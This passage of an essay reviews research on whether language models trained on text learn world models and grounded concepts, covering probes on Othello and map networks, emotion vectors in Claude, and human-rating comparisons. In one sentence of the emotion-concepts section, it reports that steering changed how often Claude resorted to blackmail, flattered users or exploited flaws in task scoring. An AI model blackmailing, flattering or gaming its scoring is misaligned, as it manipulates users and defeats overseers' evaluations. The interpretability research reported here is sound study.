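Every participant in these studies had a body and at least one working sense. Touch can give blind people much of the information they miss by not seeing. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people miming concepts produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but not for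 things they could pick up. This suggests that they knew less about things they could not explore by hand.

Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at nineteen months, but she still had touch, which a text-only model lacks. In her autobiography, she describes her teacher spelling "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

Colour is the best evidence that people can learn from words without a substitute sense, because no other sense detects it. But blind people still connect what they are told about colour to a large stock of other experience. Someone who learns that red is associated with heat has burned their fingers, and someone who learns that bright colours attract children has been a child and wanted attention. Pain-insensitive patients have also been frightened and unhappy, and have watched people cry. The studies show that people can do without one kind of experience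 while they have the others, but no study of people can show what would happen without any of them.

Human failures don't reliably predict machine failures either. Half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow, but, as Hauptman and colleagues point out, GPT-4 can give the colour of an aardvark. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read, and it retains stated facts better. Hauptman and colleagues also cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), in which some smaller language models called bananas green, a mistake that blind people do not make. The models apparently did so because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

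## What has been found inside networks trained on text

Nobody grows up without any senses, but a computer scientist can train a network only on strings of symbols and then look inside it. If the network contains an accurate record of something it was never given, such as the position on a game board, the symbols were enough for the network to learn it.

### How a probe works

A language model turns each word of a passage into a list of numbers, its activations, and each layer of the network calculates new activations from those of the layer before. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain the temperature inside a car. She runs a thousand descriptions of cars through the model, having worked out the temperature for each, and saves the activations at one layer. She then looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this formula as accurate as possible,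 where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations:

predicted temperature = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

This is a linear probe. If it also predicts the temperature for descriptions that she kept aside, the activations contain information about temperature.

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Activations preserve much of the input, so a powerful probe might calculate the temperature from the weather and the time of day even if the model never did. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by testing them on an untrained network with random weights. Even then, the model could compute the information without using it to produce its output.

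To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher edits the activations while the model is running. She leaves the text alone, changes the activations so that the probe reads 40°C instead of 20°C, and lets the later layers run. If the advice changes from "he'll be fine" to "get the dog out", the model was relying on that information. She should also try random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might alter the answer.

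### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares that the players chose, so a person with the list would have to replay the game and flip the discs to find out which moves are legal next.

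Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network from scratch to predict the next move in such lists. Each square was a "word", and the vocabulary had 60 words because the four central squares start full. Nobody gave the network the rules, or told it that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

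The move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a network on the rest. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

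They then used probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but slightly more complex two-layer probes got this down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, two-layer probes were wrong about 26% of the time.

Finally, the researchers changed the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had flipped, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes before the edit and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those positions.

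Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which they call "mine" or "yours". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can convert these records into black and white. When the researchers asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simple. If **x** is the list of activations and **d** is the direction that stands for "mine" at a certain square, then

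**x**′ = **x** + *α***d**

gives that disc to the current player, where *α* sets the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10.

The network uses more than its board record. From about the thirtieth move, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A shortcut may be enough by then, because fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board record still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

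Other researchers have repeated the central finding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

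### Whether a list of moves is language

Li and colleagues presented their experiment partly as a test of the view, which they associate with Bender and Koller, that training on sequences is inherently limiting. The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained to predict symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But a list of moves is much better training data than ordinary prose, because it records every event in order from a known starting position, and nobody lies, forgets or leaves out the obvious. A written account of a dog in a car may omit the sun, the breed and the windows. The Othello network also had 20 million games on one small board, whereas a language model has to learn about millions of subjects, some of them covered in only a few documents.

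Bender and Koller could also accept every result and still deny that the network knows what its symbols mean. The moves determine the state of the board, so a system can calculate it without any contact with a physical board. A mirror-image board would fit the lists of moves equally well, just as a world with left and right swapped would fit every text. Like the simulator of an imaginary aircraft, the network has a simple world model, but nothing connects that model to a particular physical board.

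### Colours, places and dates

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took language models trained on natural text and compared their activations for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Colours that look alike tended to have similar activations. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and the researchers traced part of this difference to how people use the words, for example in fixed phrases. The result fits the evidence from blind people that language carries a good deal of information about how colours relate, though that information doesn't specify what any colour looks like.

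Later work has shown that a model can connect such relations to something outside the text. In a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, cited by Li and colleagues, language models learned from examples in a prompt to map words for colours and directions onto a simple grounded world. Vafa and colleagues report that the larger models could place directions such as north and south correctly on grids with new layouts. A text-trained model may therefore need only a few demonstrations to connect a structure it already has to a real one.

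Findings about places and dates have been more disputed. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and events through Meta's Llama-2, which takes only text. They then trained linear probes on the model's internal activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and the relevant date for each person or event. For tens of thousands of places around the world, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark described such findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

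Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same tests on word vectors, which are much simpler. They were like those that van Paridon and Lupyan used to study colour associations. The vector for a place was the average of the vectors for the words in its name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which gave the city of Paris and the Paris of Greek myth separate vectors. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

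| What the probe reads | *R*² for latitude and longitude | Typical error | *R*² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word vectors | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 does best, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an *R*² of 0.96 or higher. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). Barenholtz also trained probes on every continent except one and tested them on the missing one, and none of the systems did well. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's typical error was more than 150 degrees of longitude, or nearly halfway around the world.

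This is evidence against the claim that Llama-2 has a unified map of the world, but it is little evidence against learning geography from text, because the simple word vectors also come from text. These vectors contain rough positions because people in the same region write about similar things in similar ways. For example, the vectors for places further east tend to be closer to the vectors for British spellings such as "organising". A system with only these associations could predict which country a town is in, but it might not be able to determine which of two nearby towns is further north.

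The largest language model Barenholtz tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which is small and old by current standards, and he left out some of Gurnee and Tegmark's data. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) covers two of the omitted sets, places in the United States and the release dates of songs, books and films, and describes curved structures for both in the same Llama-2 model. Such structures could support finer judgements than sorting by country or century, but finding them does not show that the model uses them.

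### Good directions and a bad map

Getting the next step right is weak evidence that a network knows the whole layout. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

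They proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same onward moves after two different routes to the same place. The second checks whether the moves it allows eventually differ after routes to different places. They tested networks trained on directions through Manhattan. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on slightly altered maps, and a third from random wandering. They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing a network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

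| Trips used in training | Probe finds the right intersection | Treats two routes to one place alike (1 = perfect) | Valid trips with 10% detours | Valid trips with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each network's trips were valid, and the first network usually found the shortest route. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that the third network's trips implied, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain this, because adding the same number of them to correct trips gave a much better map.

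On a familiar trip, a network can do well by continuing as similar trips usually do. A detour makes the recent sequence of moves unusual, so the network has to work out where it is and which streets lead from there. The network trained on shortest routes could rarely do this.

But a network with an accurate map can also fail at a detour because it loses track of where it is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate internal map. They could identify almost every intersection from the network's activations. For 89% of the moves they tested, they could also read off which intersection the move led to.

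The network also used the map. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and the researchers edited the network's activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. The network chose the right move from the new position in 93% of cases. It chose that move in 8% of cases when the edits were towards random intersections, and never without an edit. The network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which records the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

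They traced the bad trips to crowding. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns. When it is deep into a long trip and still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and another intersection's pattern can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. These conditions occurred at only 0.1% of the points along trips like those in its training, but at 5.4% of the points along trips like those used to draw the map. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so the network still often failed despite having a good map.

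The correction applies only to networks trained on random wandering. In those trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than one intersection in five. This measure is stricter than the share of examples in the table. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they introduced detours.

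This is a worry for learning from ordinary text, because people write with a purpose, just as champions play and taxi drivers drive with one. Few people describe every combination of weather, car and dog. A large library is probably more varied than a set of shortest routes, because it contains many purposes and includes accounts of mistakes. But a model could still learn the standard verdict on dogs in hot cars and go wrong when the car is in an underground garage or has its heater on in January. Changing one fact at a time, like adding a detour to a route, is a better test of an adviser than another version of the familiar case.

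### Predicting orbits without the law

A system may also predict well but fail to apply what it has learned to a related question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet, which Newton's law of gravity determines from the masses and the distance between them. The forces it predicted did not follow the law, and the formulas that best fitted them differed from one set of solar systems to another.

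Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but he did not have Newton's law, which also covers falling apples and tides. Similarly, the network had apparently learned methods that worked for its own task and little beyond it. An adviser needs more general knowledge to apply what it knows about a dog in a car to a rabbit in a greenhouse.

These networks were small and specialized, so their failure doesn't show that a large language model trained on physics books must fail too. Those books state Newton's law in words, but the model may still apply it inconsistently, and someone would have to test that separately.

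### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If text contains the structure of the world, networks trained on text and networks trained on images might come to represent things in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as "the Platonic representation hypothesis", after Plato's comparison of ordinary experience to shadows on the wall of a cave. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of one reality, and networks' representations become more similar as the networks get better at modelling it.

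Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by giving pictures to one and their captions to the other. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. For example, if each list for a photograph of a dog in a car contains ten pairs, and three appear in both, the photograph's score is 0.3. The overall score is the average across all the photographs. With 1,000 pairs and lists of ten, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

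Better language models agreed more closely with image networks, but the best score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that this might mean either strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences still to explain. They also pointed out that pictures and words do not carry all the same information. For example, a solar eclipse is hard to describe fully in words.

Later studies have questioned the measurements. In 2025 Ciernik and colleagues reported that two vision networks can appear more or less similar depending on the images used to compare them. In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when the networks have no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but networks trained on text and networks trained on images still tended to place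 the same items near each other.

Shared neighbours suggest that a text-trained network has learned much about which things resemble each other. This could help an adviser apply what it knows about dogs to a case about foxes, but a robot could not use it to detect whether the dog in front of it is panting.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Ethical reasoning depends on knowledge of minds as well as geography. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge of minds in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for each one.

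Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was, and also in how intense it was, much as human ratings of emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because they expected even simple models of words to show a similar pattern. Barenholtz confirmed this on stories that another researcher had produced with the same instructions. Averages of ordinary word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% by guessing. This is possible because a story about grief contains words such as "funeral" even if it never contains "grief".

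In another test, a user says that they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even though the user was cheerful in both versions. Vocabulary cannot explain this result, because the versions differ by only one digit. The model had combined the dose with information about the drug and detected a danger that the user had not noticed. A moral adviser has to make the same kind of inference, for example when an owner cheerfully mentions that their dog is waiting in the car.

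Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what Claude does. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time and used its choices to rate 64 activities, much as chess players are rated from the results of their games. "Help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about certain activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. Steering with emotion vectors also changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in how a task was scored.

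What the model has learned about emotions therefore influences its conduct, though Garcia's worry about understanding without motivation might lead one to doubt this. The influence can make its conduct better, but it can also make it worse, as a vector that made Claude behave like a hostile person would.

Barenholtz reports that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for pain in the same way and found, in each of 25 language models, a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Word vectors could do much of this, but they were poor at telling pain from intense pleasure, which every language model could do. How specific the direction is to pain depends on the comparison. When it was measured against neutral sentences, it overlapped heavily with fear and other negative emotions, so it may partly represent distress in general.

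None of the Claude results can show what text alone teaches, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images and had further training as an assistant. The word vectors come only from text, and they show that text can supply the broad arrangement of emotions, but not that it can supply the response to the overdose. A fair test would repeat the Tylenol experiment and the steering on a model trained only on text. Such work could also go beyond emotions, since *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports internal features linked to sensory and social aspects of abstract words in Google's Gemma models.

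The study also leaves open whether Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion, and they say the term does not imply any subjective experience. They found no lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current words, whether it was the user's, the assistant's or a fictional character's.

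Even the functional claim has critics. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors only adjust its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) holds that the evidence is for concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions. A novelist, for example, can use a concept of terror to decide what the characters do next without feeling afraid.

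## Comparisons with human concepts and with models that see

Even if a network arranges emotions or colours in an orderly way, its arrangement may differ from the one people share. Psychologists have collected thousands of people's answers to simple questions about words, such as how pleasant a flower is or how much people experience it by smell. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and see where its answers match people's.

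### Rating four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with about 4,442 English words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words for valence (how good or bad something is), arousal, dominance, size, gender, concreteness and how easy the thing is to imagine. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger), and through actions with each of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues call the Glasgow scales "non-sensorimotor", though they allow that emotions may involve the body too.

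The researchers questioned GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. The instructions were almost the same as those given to people. But when asked how much it experienced things by sensing or moving, a model would keep answering that it had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. The ratings therefore measure a model's knowledge of human experience, which a moral adviser also needs.

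They compared the models' ratings with people's average ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order. On valence, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. On actions with the foot or leg, the scores were only 0.38 and 0.58, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

People also disagree with one another, so a model could score below 1 and still be as close to a given person as another person would be. To test this, the researchers correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, then correlated each model run's ratings with each person's. The table counts the comparisons, each covering one model and one scale, in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agree with each other.

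| Kind of scale | Comparisons | No evidence of a gap | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Only GPT-4 succeeded on any sensory or motor comparisons. The other three models together succeeded on 9 of their 21 non-sensorimotor comparisons and none of their 33 sensory and motor ones. Finding no evidence of a gap is weaker than showing that there is none, especially in a small sample. But sample size can't explain why the researchers found more gaps on the sensory and motor scales. Those scales had much smaller human samples, with 105 and 196 pairs of people per scale compared with 22,730 for the Glasgow scales, which should have made gaps harder to detect.

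Xu and colleagues also compared whole profiles of ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, but across all the senses, people rate pasta more like noodles than roses. By this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensorimotor scales, but much less well on movement. The two Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement.

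The weakness on movement has at least two possible explanations. People may seldom write about what their bodies do, just as they seldom mention how many legs a dog has, in which case more text might help. Another possibility is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body that moves, and more text would then help much less.

### Whether images explain GPT-4's lead

Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 because it had learned from images. If so, it should have improved most on scales related to sight. They used the human ratings to measure how strongly each of the 18 scales correlates with the visual one. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. In the 2023 version,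 they also report that the pattern weakened when they replaced the visual scale with scales less related to sight.

But GPT-4 was also newer than GPT-3.5 and more capable at almost everything, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies publish too little about training to isolate the effect of images. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on some scales than on others. It already scored 0.90 on valence, but only 0.26 on imageability, where GPT-4 scored 0.91. GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on concreteness, a closely related scale, so it may have misinterpreted the imageability question.

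One of their own checks also counts against the explanation. They report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4, and take this as confirmation that language models still struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 takes only text, so if it matched GPT-4, better training on text can produce much of the improvement without images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's sensory ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. All the models tested still differed from people more than people differ from each other.

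Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of GPT-4 with a different test in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave models text descriptions of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations, along with three example ratings, and asked them to rate how similar pairs were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for colour. The best scores were lower for tastes (0.54) and for the sounds of different instruments (0.42). The text-only models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also scored above 0.6 on colour. GPT-4 improved on their average about as much for colour (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each), which photographs don't show. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that richer text was a likelier cause of the improvement than images.

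The models' similarity ratings also rose when two notes were exactly an octave apart, a distance at which Western listeners hear notes as especially alike. The researchers had collected the pitch data recently, so the models could not have memorized it. The colour results are less impressive because the researchers described each colour by its hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue, and a model could answer fairly well by comparing these numbers. Still, as with the colour knowledge of people born blind, text seems to convey how sensations relate to one another better than it conveys how much an activity involves the legs.

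Poor ratings may also understate what a model contains. In reply to Xu and colleagues, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) argues that weak sensory representations do not rule out better ones.

### Nearly the same model, with and without images

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides its training on images, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of images. A fairer comparison is between a text-only model and a vision-language model made by training that same model further on images. This comparison is still imperfect, because the further training usually includes captions and other text, but the two models share most of their training.

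Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, used pairs like this to test knowledge of the senses. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions without pictures, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether your elbows are above your hips when your hands are behind your back. Across four pairs, the version that had learned from images scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% correctly, compared with 86% for people. Nearly all the models did worse on visual questions than on questions about the other senses, especially when they had to work out positions or rotate a shape.

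Training on images may do more to help a model use what it already knows than to change what it knows. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared matched models with and without visual training on text questions that required knowing, for instance, that a dog is an animal. The models with visual training often did better, but tests of the taxonomic knowledge itself found no significant difference. The two kinds of model did differ in how they represented the questions.

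*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared matched vision-language models (VLMs) and large language models (LLMs) with people reading. Fifty-two adults read 148 sentences from science and technology articles in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. The models received the same sentences, without images. The researchers used each model's attention, which is how strongly it connects each word to earlier ones, to predict the readers' brain activity and how often their eyes jumped back to reread.

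The models with visual training predicted brain activity no better overall than their language-only counterparts. In all three pairs, the difference fell within the narrow range that the researchers had treated as practically zero. In two pairs, visual training improved predictions of rereading, and its effect on predictions of brain activity grew as sentences became more visual. But differences in how visual the sentences were explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in that effect between sentences. The third pair, whose developers had altered the language model only lightly, showed neither advantage.

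Images might matter more to a learner that has read little. The BabyLM competition tests this with small models trained on roughly as much language as a child meets. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reviews the results and finds them modest. Most entries that used images did not beat the competition's standard models, and training on captions sometimes made models worse at language because captions are simple and repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025), Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots found a clearer benefit for models that learn from text. Visual training helped these models separate words by meaning, but it did not help models that learn from speech to do so.

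Adding images has had small effects on what models know about the world when people question them in words. This is encouraging for the use of text-trained models as advisers, but the way developers add images may partly explain why the effects are small. Most of these models learned to match still pictures to sentences, whereas a child links the sight of a dog to its weight, its warmth and what it does next.

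### How reading prepares a model to see

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much training on text helps a model once it gets images. They trained language models from scratch on chosen kinds of text, connected each one to a network that processes images, and trained the combination briefly on pictures with captions and instructions. They then tested each combination on 16 sets of questions about images. Because they controlled the text, they could attribute differences in the results to differences in what the language models had been trained on.

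Descriptions of how things look helped, but a small amount gave nearly all the benefit. Increasing the share of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning kept improving the results until it reached about 75% of the text. The best mixture in a further search contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. The exact proportions may not hold up, because average scores in that search ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 and each mixture was trained only once, with the same random seed. The overall pattern also appeared with two other image networks.

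Text helped most where the models had to reason about a picture, for example by counting objects or working out how they were arranged. Recognizing what was in the picture depended more on the image network and on the later visual training. When Han and colleagues removed training examples that practised perception, scores for reading text and charts in images fell most. Removing examples that practised visual reasoning lowered scores much less, apparently because the models had already learned to reason from text.

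The security robot in the car park would need both abilities. Reading might help it work out where the shade will move, but it would still have to learn from images which shape on the back seat is a dog.

### What "justice" brings to mind

Ratings show whether a model can answer a question about feeling or movement, but not whether it mentions feelings unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models for such unprompted mentions in *The Grounding Gap*, their 2026 study of abstract words.

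The researchers gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. Human participants had done the same task in an earlier study. A person might respond to "justice" with a courtroom, a judge, anger at seeing someone get away with a crime, or a related word such as "fairness". The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, feelings and inner states, social content, and word associations. They then checked whether the nouns that people often answered with feelings were also the ones the model often answered with feelings, and did the same for the other categories.

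No model's average correlation with people was above about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at an estimated 0.97. The models gave too many word associations and too few feelings and inner states, and they agreed with one another more than with people. Larger models did no better. The two top scorers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, take only text, while Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which accept images, scored lower, so the gap between models and people isn't simply a result of learning from text alone.

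The human participants were German speakers, and the models worked with English translations, which probably lowered the correlations. Translation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in a second experiment, based on answers from a different group of participants, the best models scored only about 0.33 to 0.36, compared with a human figure of 0.91. Another model sorted the answers, but sorting those of three leading models by hand changed the results very little. The best score for concrete words in the second experiment was only 0.53, also far below the human figure, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

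The same 21 models did much better when they rated 751 nouns directly. They rated how strongly they related each noun to 14 kinds of experience, including colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. The best average correlation was 0.76. The main text estimates the human ceiling at about 0.89, but an appendix gives 0.78, which would put the best model almost level with people. The table shows five of the models, and its fifth column averages emotion, morality, thought and polarity (how positive or negative a word is).

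| Model | Accepts images | Senses | Movement | Emotion, morality, thought, polarity | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Xu and colleagues found that older models were weak on the senses, but the strongest recent models, including some that take only text, largely no longer have this weakness. Movement is still a problem, and larger models are not reliably better at it. Qwen3-VL 8B accepts images and is about the same size as the text-only Qwen3 8B, yet its sensory ratings are far worse. The two models' training probably differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that images made the ratings worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the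 idea that a model needs images to rate sensory words well.

Small models may contain more sensory information than their ratings suggest. Chlapanis and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. For most rating scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for senses on which the models' own ratings were poor. These correlations would be somewhat lower on new words, because each feature was chosen as the best match from many candidates. Strengthening the social feature in the smaller model increased the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points. However, the features also responded to words outside their category.

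The models therefore seem to have learned roughly how "justice" relates to feeling, but feeling doesn't come up in their lists as it does in people's. This might be a habit, since developers train assistants to give clear, informative answers, and "fairness" explains the word better than a memory of being cheated does. A user can overcome the habit by asking about feelings, but part of moral competence is noticing what nobody has pointed out. A dog owner who asks only how hot the car will get may never ask how the dog will feel. The evidence for this worry is indirect, because listing associations for a word is a different task from reading about a case. However, Claude did react to the dangerous dose of Tylenol when nobody had mentioned danger.

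### The dimensions a moral verdict uses

Few moral judgments depend on how much people experience things with their legs. Knowledge of movement matters mainly for judging what somebody could have done. Few people would blame a frail passer-by for failing to smash a car window or lift out a thirty-kilogram dog, but anyone judging the case has to know roughly how hard those things are. A description can supply some of this knowledge by mentioning the passer-by's age or bad shoulder. The security robot would have to judge its own strength and reach, because nobody could describe every situation to it in advance.

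Among the senses, interoception probably matters most, since thirst, nausea and the feeling of overheating are much of what is bad about being shut in a hot car. On the interoception scale, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people much less than people agree with each other, whereas GPT-4 did about as well as another person would. DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that the text-only GPT-3.5 failed at least partly because it was an early model, and not only because of any limit on what text can teach.

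The models' ratings on the dimensions closest to ethics are among those that best match people's. GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 on valence without any images, and Llama 3.1 70B was only slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on emotion, morality, thought and polarity. This makes sense because people often write about what they like, fear and condemn. But a model can rate "suffering" as very bad and "convenience" as mildly good, as most people would, and still be unable to judge how twenty minutes of a dog's distress compare with a quick trip to the shops. A model that matches people's average ratings also reproduces their prejudices.

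Ratings also can't show whether a model knows what suffering is like. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that researchers can test a text-only model only on things that people can put into words, and that a model might learn anything of that kind from text. His examples include pain, which the writer Elaine Scarry thought resists language. Yet patients who fill in the McGill Pain Questionnaire choose from groups of words such as "throbbing" and "pulsing", and their choices give doctors some reliable information about the cause. A text-trained adviser could learn to use such reports, but a dog can't provide them, so someone has to watch the dog for signs of pain.

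## Learning what actions cause without acting

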